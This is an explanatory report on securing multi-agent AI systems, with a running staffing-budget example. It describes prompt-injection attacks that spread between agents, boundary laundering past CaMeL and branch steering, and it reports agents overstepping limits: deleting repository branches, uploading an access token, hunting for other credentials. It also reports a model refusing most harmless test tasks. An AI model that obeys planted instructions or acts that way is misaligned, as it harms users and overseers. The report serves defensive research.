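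ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. AppOmni reports no change to the default settings. It advises customers to require human approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different jobs in separate teams. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the risk, but its account describes a specific test and the settings that made it possible.

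This was a researcher's demonstration, not a known theft from a customer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of known prompt-injection incidents, found that attacks had grown from two stages in 2023 to as many as five. Its example of an attack spreading between agents is also a demonstration, from 2024, in which planted instructions copied themselves from one agent to the next. Triedman and colleagues report that this attack led systems built on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

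### Do newer models resist?

The best recent models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests, so that an orchestrator divided each task among two to four subagents. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never in 949 attempts with GPT-5.5.

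Claude Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in the test, so some of its resistance may have been general caution. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a much weaker model, succeeded only 2.1% of the time, perhaps because it often failed at tasks of any kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show it would resist attacks designed to get around its defences, since such attacks have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests.

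*On Task, Off Track* (2026) found one such weakness, though it tested individual agents, not teams. Newer models almost always ignored a planted request to pursue a preset goal. They did worse when the attack pushed them towards a wrong result close to what the user wanted.

| Model | Preset goal, one attempt | Similar but wrong result, one attempt | Similar but wrong result, within three attempts |
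| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

With these models, one attempt succeeded only 1.4% to 2.1% of the time when the similar result was harmful and not just incorrect. For the staffing budget, this suggests that a current model would probably notice a request for the payroll file on a web page. It would be more likely to accept a page that led it to the wrong wage forecast, and the orchestrator would have little reason to question the result.

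Cheaper models are still vulnerable to attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was vulnerable in 41.9% of runs, more than the much older GPT-4o-mini at 33.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was vulnerable in only 8.4%, but attacks reduced its success at the user's own tasks from 75.0% to 52.6%. Designers often choose small models like these for subagents that read a lot of outside text, and the *OMNI-LEAK* results suggest that resistance to attacks matters most in those subagents.

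### What widens or narrows the damage

If the orchestrator's conversation contains a planted request, every subagent forked from it receives the request too. Passing on a short summary instead isn't necessarily safer. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attack when all the agents were Claude, but failed to notice it after a weaker subagent had paraphrased it. A fixed format is probably safer than either a full history or a summary. If the research subagent can return only a percentage, a date and a web address, an attacker can still make the percentage wrong but has little room to ask for the payroll file.

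Planted text, like private data, can remain in other agents' contexts after someone deletes the original. Yang and colleagues point out that shared memory and newly started subagents can preserve an attack, and that researchers have studied how attacks spread much more than how systems recover from them.

Broad tools increase the damage an agent can do once an attack has misled it. In Paul and Nandy's tests, role limits did not reduce the 31% success rate of attacks through messages between agents, but they blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. A tool also needs to be narrow in practice, as the file-search program in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment shows. Letting the email subagent write only to the finance team, as suggested earlier, would also keep the payroll file from reaching an outside address.

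Automatic discovery lets an attacker use tools that the first agent doesn't have. The number of agents seems to matter less than what they can do. When Naik and colleagues added a reporting agent and a calendar agent to their system, leaks became somewhat more common with some models and less common with others. At ServiceNow, the agent that read the ticket could find one that changed records, which was enough for the attack to work. Putting the two agents in separate teams would have blocked this attack, but separation helps less when one orchestrator has to use both agents. In the staffing example, the research subagent doesn't need to contact the email subagent, but its report goes to an orchestrator that can.

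## What authority should pass down with a task?

Suppose the orchestrator acts on the planted request from the web page and tells the email subagent to send the payroll file to an outside address. The email subagent normally has to follow the orchestrator's instructions to be useful. But the user never asked for this email, and the orchestrator has no authority of its own to send the file to a stranger. A designer therefore has to decide whose instructions each agent should follow and, because models sometimes follow the wrong ones, what a subagent is able to do when that happens.

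### Whose instructions count?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on. These are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products with Claude) and users. Everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including another company's negotiating agent, a search result or a shared document. Claude should treat instructions from non-principals as information, so if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take note of them but not carry them out just because they are there.

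The same roles apply when Claude directs copies of itself. The orchestrator acts as the operator or user for its subagents, and treats anything they send back as information rather than instructions. The payroll subagent should therefore act on "find the engineering total", but the orchestrator should not treat "give me write access" in the subagent's report as an order. Claude doesn't have to obey agents outside this chain of command, and may treat them with suspicion if they behave adversarially.

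Anthropic also limits how far a subagent should obey. Claude should treat an operator as a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer", and give it less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. Claude should also be warier of requests to unlock unusual behaviour than of requests for more caution. By that reasoning, an orchestrator could readily accept a report's advice to hold the budget until personnel confirms the departures, but still refuse its request for the payroll file. Too much caution can also cause problems, as it did when the reviewer blocked legitimate tasks after reading a fake approval.

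OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose current version came out on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document now groups its rules around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new text with an older one and found the ranking of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

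In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) puts its own fixed rules at the top of that ranking, followed by system messages, developers, users and weak defaults. Tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. The ranking has no separate place for messages from other agents, so their authority depends on how the surrounding program labels them. The orchestrator's task usually reaches the subagent as a user message, which has authority, and the subagent's report usually comes back as a tool result, which has none. In practice, this gives much the same result as Anthropic's rules.

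A user or developer can, however, lend authority to a source that would otherwise have none, for example by writing "follow the instructions on our security wiki". In OpenAI's example, an attacker has added instructions to the wiki page to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and ask the user to confirm. Similarly, if a designer wrote "do whatever the research subagent recommends" in the orchestrator's instructions, anyone who could influence the research subagent would have some of the designer's authority.

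The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also forbids a model from starting subagents unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. It lists starting subagents among high-risk activities, alongside hacking and deception. An agent that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and any subagents they start, keep to the same limits and respect later changes, including requests to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating. For example, an orchestrator that may not email outsiders should not have an email subagent do it.

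Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers orchestrators and subagents directly, but in only a few paragraphs, and Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance. The essay *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* is therefore a little harsh in saying that the document "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". A larger limitation is that the constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in the experiments on obedience between agents, some older models fell far short of such rules.

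### When an unapproved task looks approved

Both companies assign authority by a message's role in the conversation. Anthropic states explicitly that authority depends on this role, not on what kind of entity fills it. This creates a difficulty for subagents even if every model follows the rules perfectly.

The user in the staffing example wrote, "Prepare next quarter's staffing budget and email it to the finance team." The orchestrator later decided to email the payroll file to an outsider, and anyone reading its conversation can see that this doesn't match the request. But the email subagent starts a new conversation, which contains only the orchestrator's message, "Send the payroll file to this address." Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a subagent "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message, so tasks look fully authorized". A well-behaved email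 subagent could obey because the request seems to come from the user.

This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something the user hadn't intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to models taking too much initiative. If an orchestrator decided on its own to correct entries in the salary table, the payroll subagent would receive that task in the same form as one the user had requested.

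The orchestrator could add "the user has approved this" to the task, but it could write that even if it were false. It would help more if the program copied the user's exact words into the subagent's prompt, because the orchestrator could not alter them. However, the subagent would still have to judge whether the user's request covered the task, and it would also receive background that the designer may have wanted to withhold.

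Another option is to get the user's approval for more of the work at the start. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature that shows the user a complete plan to edit and approve before any work begins. If the only email in the approved plan is to the finance team, an email to an outsider is clearly not part of the plan. But a plan may not mention every task that an orchestrator later hands out, and Anthropic says subagents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer the work.

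### Overlapping permissions

A safer design doesn't depend entirely on the subagent recognising an improper task. It also limits the subagent's rights, so that some improper tasks are impossible. Let U be the set of actions the user granted for this job, O the actions the orchestrator is able to take, and N the actions the subagent's task needs. The subagent should get only the actions in all three sets:

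R = U ∩ O ∩ N.

Suppose the orchestrator in the staffing example runs under the finance manager's account. The table works out the payroll subagent's rights.

| Action | User granted it | Orchestrator holds it | Payroll task needs it | Payroll subagent gets it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read salary totals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Count confirmed and unconfirmed leavers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
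| Read bonus totals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read individual salaries | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change the salary table | No | Yes | No | No |
| Search the web | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Email the finance team | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Email outside addresses | No | Yes | No | No |

The payroll subagent gets two of the eight rights. If it inherited all the orchestrator's rights, it would get seven, including the ability to change salaries and email salary details to strangers. Inheritance is convenient because nobody has to work out what a task needs, and it happens when a fork copies its parent's tools. Inheritance was also the weakness in the ServiceNow demonstration. Categorising a support ticket requires access only to that ticket, so the overlap rule would have prevented any agent from opening the restricted one.

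Each of the three sets prevents a different problem. N keeps the payroll subagent from searching the web, even though the user allowed web searches for a different part of the job. O keeps delegation from creating new rights, so an orchestrator without access to bonus totals can't give that access to a subagent. Anthropic has a similar rule for people, under which operators can't give users more trust than the operators have themselves.

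The user's grant (U) matters most if an attacker misleads the orchestrator. The orchestrator usually decides what a task needs (N), so an attacker could persuade it that the email subagent needs to write to an outside address. The overlap between U and N would still exclude that address, because the user never granted it. This protection works only if the program records U somewhere the orchestrator can't edit. Otherwise, the orchestrator could add the outside address to U as easily as to N.

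The rule also works over several levels. If the payroll subagent starts its own subagent, the new agent gets only the rights in R that its smaller task needs. This step can't add rights, so no agent can have more rights than the agents above it.

Limits on money or time need different treatment because money and time get used up. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to book a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000. Suppose the model delegates flights to one subagent and the hotel to another, and copies the limit to both. They could spend $8,000 together without either exceeding its limit. The program therefore has to divide the budget or have both subagents draw on one shared total. The same applies to a limit on the number of emails or database queries.

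The payroll subagent in the table still can't read bonus totals, although it needs them and the user allowed it. It should report this so that the orchestrator can ask someone with access. OpenAI asks its models to do roughly this when they can't finish a task within the agreed scope. The danger is that an agent will look for another way in. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other access tokens, which might have been meant for different work.

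### What did the user actually grant?

Users rarely list the actions they are allowing. The request "Prepare the staffing budget" clearly covers reading salary totals and probably covers searching for wage forecasts, but it less clearly covers correcting an obvious error in the salary table.

Anthropic recommends a narrow interpretation of user requests for Claude Code's automatic checks, which treat whatever an agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" is not permission to delete a whole batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" is not an instruction to fix it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the user hasn't approved cancelling that job, which might belong to a colleague.

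Standing permissions can be misleading as well. Some Claude Code users let the agent run any command without asking, which is convenient when they are watching it closely. When a user turns on automatic approval, Claude Code ignores these broad permissions but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

OpenAI suggests writing the grant as a structured record. Its example has fields for the allowed tools, limits on how the model may use them, the maximum cost and the latest time, plus a free-text field for other details. A program can check an action against this record without interpreting a conversation. For the staffing budget, the record might allow only the finance team's address and expire at the end of the day.

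Asking the user about every step could remove most of the uncertainty, but people stop reading questions that appear too often. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests are no doubt harmless, but a user who has just approved thirty may approve the next without noticing that it contains an outside address. Frequent questions can therefore make U larger than the user intended. It seems better to ask once about the overall limits and again only when a task would exceed them.

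### Passes that get narrower

A set of permissions has no effect until something enforces it. When the payroll subagent sends a query, the database needs evidence that the subagent may read the answer. This evidence is a credential, usually a token, meaning here a string of characters that works like an electronic pass. (It has nothing to do with the tokens of text that models process.)

The simplest approach is to give the subagent the finance manager's pass, but this gives it all the manager's access, and the database's records show only that the finance manager ran a query. A better approach is to exchange that pass for a weaker one. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to people's accounts, has an extension for this called token exchange. The program sends an authorisation server proof of whom the request is for and who will be acting, and requests specific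 access. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token for that access.

The new token can identify both the finance manager and the payroll subagent, and can list earlier agents in the chain for record-keeping. OAuth also allows a form of exchange in which the token identifies only the finance manager, which hides the agent's involvement from the database. A designer who wants to know which agent did what should avoid that form.

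The standard leaves the server to decide how much access to grant. Nipu and colleagues describe a similar gap in two newer standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Both let a program issue tokens with limited rights but don't specify who should get which rights. The overlap rule could fill that gap. A server that applied it would refuse a token for the salary table even if the orchestrator requested one.

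Tokens can also contain the kinds of conditions on delegation described earlier. The payroll subagent needs no helpers, so its token could forbid it from passing on any rights.

Short expiry times limit the damage if someone steals a token. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the thief can use it for half of that life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. However, a long task then needs frequent renewals, and the subagent has to stop if the server that renews tokens is unavailable.

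Expiry also makes access simple to withdraw, since the server can refuse to renew the token. The payroll subagent might then keep its access for up to 15 minutes. If that is too long, the database can check with the server before every query that the token is still valid, which makes withdrawal almost immediate but delays each query. Nipu and colleagues associate this kind of repeated checking with zero trust, a security approach set out by the US standards agency NIST, in which a system never relies on an earlier check.

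When someone withdraws authority, every agent down the chain has to lose it. If the finance manager cancels the budget, the orchestrator's token and every token derived from it should stop working. The server can ensure this by tracking which tokens came from which. Without such a record, the program should at least make each subagent's token expire no later than its parent's. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly require every scope to include a time after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one. But those rules rely on the model to stop, whereas an expired token stops working whatever the model does. Neither safeguard can recall an email or remove salaries from another agent's context.

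With tokens like these, a line in the database's log might read:

> 10:42. Payroll subagent 7, for orchestrator 3, for the finance manager. Read the engineering salary total. Task: staffing budget. Access ends 10:55.

If the total later turned out to be wrong, the finance team could find the agent and task responsible. The number identifies one run of the subagent, since a company may start hundreds of subagents from the same instructions. However, the log can't show why the orchestrator assigned the task. If a web page had led it to do so, the chain would still begin with the finance manager. The company would need a provenance record to find the page.

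### Checks when work changes hands

Narrow permissions can't stop every improper task, since the email subagent could still send individual salaries to the finance team. The system also needs to check whether each task matches what the user wanted.

Claude Code has such a check in auto mode, where a classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", decides in place of the user. According to Anthropic, most actions never reach the classifier because Claude Code automatically allows read-only tools and edits to the project's own files. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the starting of subagents.

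The classifier runs on the model Sonnet 4.6 and receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent can't get an action approved with an argument like "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually appear. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions.

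When an orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier checks it before the subagent starts, while the user's request is still available for comparison. In the staffing example, the classifier would compare the user's request to email a budget to the finance team with the orchestrator's attempt to start a subagent that emails the payroll file to someone else. It can refuse the delegation, in which case the orchestrator receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

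The classifier also reviews everything the subagent did once it finishes, because a harmless task can go wrong partway through if the subagent reads planted instructions. If the classifier finds something suspicious, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top of the report before passing it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator still receives the report, so it can use a sound wage forecast from a subagent that also read a malicious page.

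A warning alone is weak protection. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, detecting planted claims without blocking them had almost no effect. Unlike that setup, Claude Code has a classifier that also checks what the orchestrator does next. If the orchestrator ignores the warning and tries to email the payroll file, the classifier has another chance to block it. But if the only problem is a false wage forecast, the orchestrator may put it in the budget, and no later action will look improper.

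The classifier first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then does a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions allowed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks allowed, of 1,000 artificial ones |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
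| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These are the classifier's overall rates, not rates for hand-offs specifically. At 0.4%, it would block about one in every 250 harmless actions, which is tolerable if the agent can try another approach. The 17% is the most relevant figure for tasks that a user never approved, but it is the least certain. It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

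Anthropic describes auto mode as a clear improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run without any checks, but possibly worse for people who review every action carefully. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. Emailing a company's salaries is probably high-stakes, so the finance manager should personally approve the final message and its recipients.

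### Permissions that depend on a trust score

All these limits stay the same whatever the subagent's track record. Under Trust-Gated Capability Control, the scheme from Nipu and colleagues introduced earlier, an agent's permissions change with its record. The scheme keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each of five aspects of trust: whether the agent makes reliable claims, cooperates, keeps to its role, is accountable to others, and follows the organisation's rules.

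The main idea is that a good score on one aspect should not make up for a bad score on another. An agent could be polite and cooperative while inventing salary totals. The scheme therefore lowers the scores that depend on a weak one. If aspect j depends on aspect k to a degree c between 0 and 1, the program multiplies the score for j by

1 − c(1 − Tₖ),

where Tₖ is the score for k. For example, suppose an agent scores 0.75 for keeping to its role but only 0.125 for reliability. If c is 0.5, its role score falls to 0.42.

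The program then combines the five adjusted scores E₁ to E₅ using

Φ = (Σ wⱼEⱼᵖ)^(1/p),

where the weights wⱼ add up to one and p is negative. The more negative p is, the closer Φ gets to the lowest score, and in the limit it equals the lowest score. This is the weakest-link rule. With four adjusted scores of 0.75, one of 0.125 and equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.625. With p set to −6, the value the researchers used, Φ is only 0.16. If a permission required 0.55, the agent would keep it under the average and lose it under the combined score.

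The weights also change over time, giving more influence to whichever aspect has recently caused the most harm. An agent can receive a permission only if its combined score is high enough and it scores high enough on each aspect the permission requires.

Nipu and colleagues tested the scheme on one simulated agent, without a language model. The program generated random passes and failures for each aspect, with a pass rate of about 90% for the first 80 steps. Then the agent's reliability fell to 30% while its cooperation stayed at 93%. Over 400 runs, the scheme withdrew the agent's high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop. A system that measured only cooperation would never have withdrawn it.

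Revoking permissions this quickly might mean that an honest agent loses them after a few unlucky failures. The paper doesn't report how often this would happen. Under its update rule, three checks at the new failure rate would typically lower the reliability score only from 0.75 to about 0.7. The combined score fell below the 0.55 threshold so soon that it was probably already close to it.

The test also used an attacker whose dishonesty showed up in the checks. The scheme needs informative checks and a designer who knows which aspects depend on which and has chosen sensible thresholds. An agent that behaved perfectly until its one harmful action would still have excellent scores when it took that action. Even 3.1 steps is too slow for the email subagent, which can send the payroll file in one step.

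### Fixed limits or earned trust?

The strongest argument for earned trust is that designers can't predict every failure. A payroll subagent may work well for months and then start returning wrong totals because someone renamed a column in the database. Fixed permissions would let it continue, but a trust score that fell after several failed checks would lead the program to suspend it.

A good record is much weaker evidence than a run of failures. If an agent has passed n independent checks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A designer would need about 300 clean checks to rule out a failure rate above 1%. A company that prepares four staffing budgets a year and checks each one once would take 75 years to complete that many checks.

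It is also unclear what the record should belong to. An isolated payroll subagent exists for a few minutes and runs perhaps six queries, so it has almost no history of its own. The program could keep one shared score for all subagents with the same model, instructions and tools. That score would build up faster, but a new model would make the old record much less relevant. The record also might not apply to a different kind of task, since hundreds of correct salary totals are very weak evidence of how the same model would respond to a planted instruction.

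Fixed permissions work without evidence of a subagent's reliability or a good way to measure it. If the email subagent's token works only for the finance team's address, that limit applies regardless of the subagent's record. However, designers tend to make fixed permissions too broad so that unusual tasks don't fail. A record of past work could help by showing which permissions a subagent has never used.

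The two approaches can work together if trust only ever removes rights. Let S(t) be the permissions that an agent's score supports at time t. The agent's rights would then be

R(t) = U ∩ O ∩ N ∩ S(t).

A falling score could take away the payroll subagent's access to the database, but no score could let it see individual salaries or use email. An attacker who made an agent behave well for months would gain nothing beyond what the user had already granted.

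Earned trust could still reduce how often people check the work. After twenty correct totals, the finance team might recalculate one in three instead of all of them, and go back to checking every total if it found a wrong one. Some errors would get through, but the team can correct a wrong total in the next version of the budget. It can't take back an email, so the limit on the email subagent's recipients should stay in place however well the subagent has performed.

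## Do secure agents add up to a secure system?

Permission limits can't stop every leak. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues prove in *DelegateGuard* (2026) that a monitor which ignores message content can't prevent leaks through a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. Protecting every subagent against prompt injection as well doesn't guarantee a safe system, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 for one of the strictest defences available.

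### How CaMeL protects one agent

That defence is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, whereas many other defences try to filter out malicious text or train models to ignore it. CaMeL follows Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models.

Suppose a single agent with CaMeL had to prepare the whole staffing budget. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the web or the database. It writes the whole job as a program, which might look like this in simplified form:

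```
page   = search_web("engineering wage forecast 2027")
rise   = reading_model("What pay rise does this page forecast?", page)
total  = query_payroll("engineering, January to March")
budget = reading_model("Write a staffing budget from these figures.", total, rise)
send_email("finance team", budget)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When the search returns a page, the interpreter stores it under the name `page`, and the planning model never reads it. A second model, the reading model, gets the page and the question about it. It has no tools, so an instruction on the page to send the payroll file can't make it send anything. At worst, the reading model returns a wrong value for `rise`.

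The interpreter also records which sources each value depends on. Here it would record that `budget` depends on a web page and payroll data. Before each tool call, it can check these records against a security policy, such as a ban on emailing anything derived from payroll data to people not authorized to read it.

The separation between the two models gives the agent control-flow integrity, which means it can only follow a plan that comes from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a step. If the program said "search again if the forecast is above 5%", a malicious page could cause or prevent a second search, but it couldn't add a step that emails a stranger.

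### How one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL and with GPT-5.2 as both the planning and the reading model. An orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent, and the notification agent could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants' details on Slack. To simulate an attack, the researchers planted a line in the database containing a request to send the details to an outside email address.

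The database agent's program fetched the records, including the planted line, and returned them without the agent's planning model reading them. The orchestrator's program had the reading model summarise the records, then called the notification agent with an instruction like "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The attack had not changed either program.

However, the planted line had survived the summary and was now part of the notification agent's instruction, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The notification agent's planning model read the line and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

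Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Every agent followed a plan based on its own instruction, so each one kept its control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole did something the user had never asked for. In Yang and colleagues' classification, this is a composition-induced failure, which appears only when agents or steps combine. It happens because a subagent receives the orchestrator's words where it expects the user's, a cause Anthropic also identified in Claude Code.

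Protecting each agent separately still stops attacks that have to change the plan of the agent that reads the planted text. For example, the *OMNI-LEAK* attack works only if the database subagent adds a query for private data, and it failed in all five attempts against agents with CaMeL.

### When do individual guarantees carry over?

Peters-Gill and colleagues then asked when protecting each agent is enough to protect the system. They considered systems shaped like a tree, in which every subagent has one parent and treats that parent as its user. They made two assumptions about what the agents can do:

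- For every tool an agent has, some request would make the agent use it and return the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools, some request would make the agent use one and then give the other an input that depends on the result. Calling a subagent counts as using a tool, and the two tools can be the same.

Under these assumptions, a system with more than one agent lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even when every agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

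This is because an agent whose tool returns untrusted data, such as the research subagent with its web search, must have a subagent or a parent in any tree with more than one agent. If it has a subagent, some request would make it search the web and put the result in that subagent's instruction. If it has a parent, some request would make the parent ask it for a wage forecast and then call it again with a question that quotes the answer. In both cases, an agent plans its work from an instruction that contains text from the web.

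Two agents are therefore enough for the problem to arise, and the planted text can even return to the subagent that first found it. The system is no longer guaranteed to prevent the problem, but the proof shows only that some risky request exists. It doesn't show that ordinary requests are dangerous or that a model would obey the planted text.

The assumptions seem reasonable, since an orchestrator that could never use one subagent's answer in a request to another would have little value. The security guarantees of individual agents therefore extend to the whole system only if every tool returns trusted data, or if something keeps tool results out of instructions.

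*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together if the goal needs a combination of their abilities. Testing the payroll and email subagents separately, for example, would not reveal that together they can leak a salary. This can happen without an attacker, so control-flow integrity wouldn't remove the problem.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

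Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a fix called multi-CaMeL. Each call to a subagent contains a message, which the subagent's planning model reads, and a set of named values, which that model doesn't read.

Suppose a web page has planted the request for the payroll file, and the line has found its way into the text of the staffing budget. With ordinary CaMeL on each agent, the orchestrator's program might call the email subagent like this:

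```
email_agent("Email this budget to the finance team: " + budget)
```

The email subagent's planning model would read the whole budget, including the planted line, and might add a step that sends out the payroll file. With multi-CaMeL, the call would be:

```
email_agent(
    message   = "Email the budget to the finance team.",
    variables = {"budget": budget},
)
```

The planning model now reads only the one-sentence message. It writes a program that fetches the value named `budget` and sends it to the finance team. The finance team will still receive the planted line as part of the budget, but the email subagent's plan has no step for sending the payroll file.

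The orchestrator's planning model has instructions to use the two channels this way, but the guarantee holds even if the model doesn't follow them, because the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result. The interpreter also keeps the record of sources attached to each value as it moves between agents, so a policy can still account for the payroll data in the budget.

With these rules, every planning model works only from trusted text. One could replace each subagent call in the orchestrator's plan with that subagent's own plan, and continue down the tree. The result would be one large plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so the whole system has control-flow integrity.

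### A small gain on the benchmark

The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, the multi-agent version of AgentDojo. It has 97 harmless tasks and 35 attacker goals, in settings such as banking and travel. Dividing the tools among subagents changed the average score on harmless tasks by less than a point, so MultiAgentDojo is about as difficult as AgentDojo.

Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no added protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all of the measured improvement came from protecting the agents individually. About nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded against the separately protected agents, all by boundary laundering against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model faced 949 attacks, so zero successes against multi-CaMeL is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% per model.

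The main benefit of multi-CaMeL is its guarantee. AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to cross from one agent to the next. An attacker who knew about boundary laundering could write text more likely to survive a summary and influence the agent that received it, and the three-agent example shows that such an attack can work.

With the guarantee, the agents complete substantially fewer tasks. The table also includes AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator directs four subagents. In each group of columns, "separate" means that CaMeL is applied to each agent individually.

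| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Separate | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Separate | Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
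| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Claude Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the overall loss in performance modest for the strongest models, which is fair for those 45 tasks and for GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench. But GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points on MultiAgentDojo, where it had resisted every attack without CaMeL. The average across all five models fell from 68% to 35%.

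Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before any data arrived. If a result showed that the task needed another step, the agent couldn't add one. Sometimes a subagent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, which its parent's program used without detecting the mismatch. In the staffing example, last quarter's salary total could end up in next quarter's budget.

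The scores may also overstate how useful some of the completed work was. In one task, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. Under multi-CaMeL, the planning model couldn't read the sites, so it wrote the feedback into the program in advance. It praised the "clean design" of a site that contained only a short introduction, an email address and an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as a successful defence that completed the task. A better program would have had the reading model write the feedback.

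### What the guarantee leaves out

Control-flow integrity does not ensure that the data in a plan is true. If a malicious page lists a 9% pay rise instead of 4%, the agents will follow the approved plan and send the finance team a wrong budget.

In an attack called branch steering, an attacker uses false data to choose between steps the plan already allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planning model writes steps such as "if a cookie notice is visible, close it" before the agent sees any page. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so the agent clicks it and opens the attacker's site.

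One response is to limit in advance what each branch may do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that restricts each branch's web requests and tool calls. The system blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks. Such restrictions could keep an agent away from an unapproved site, but they wouldn't correct a false forecast on an approved one.

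Planning in advance also works badly when the necessary steps depend on what the agent reads. If the finance manager writes "do what the auditor's email asks", those steps are in an email that the planning model may not see. For tasks on a screen, Foerster and colleagues had the planning model anticipate as many situations as possible. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working normally.

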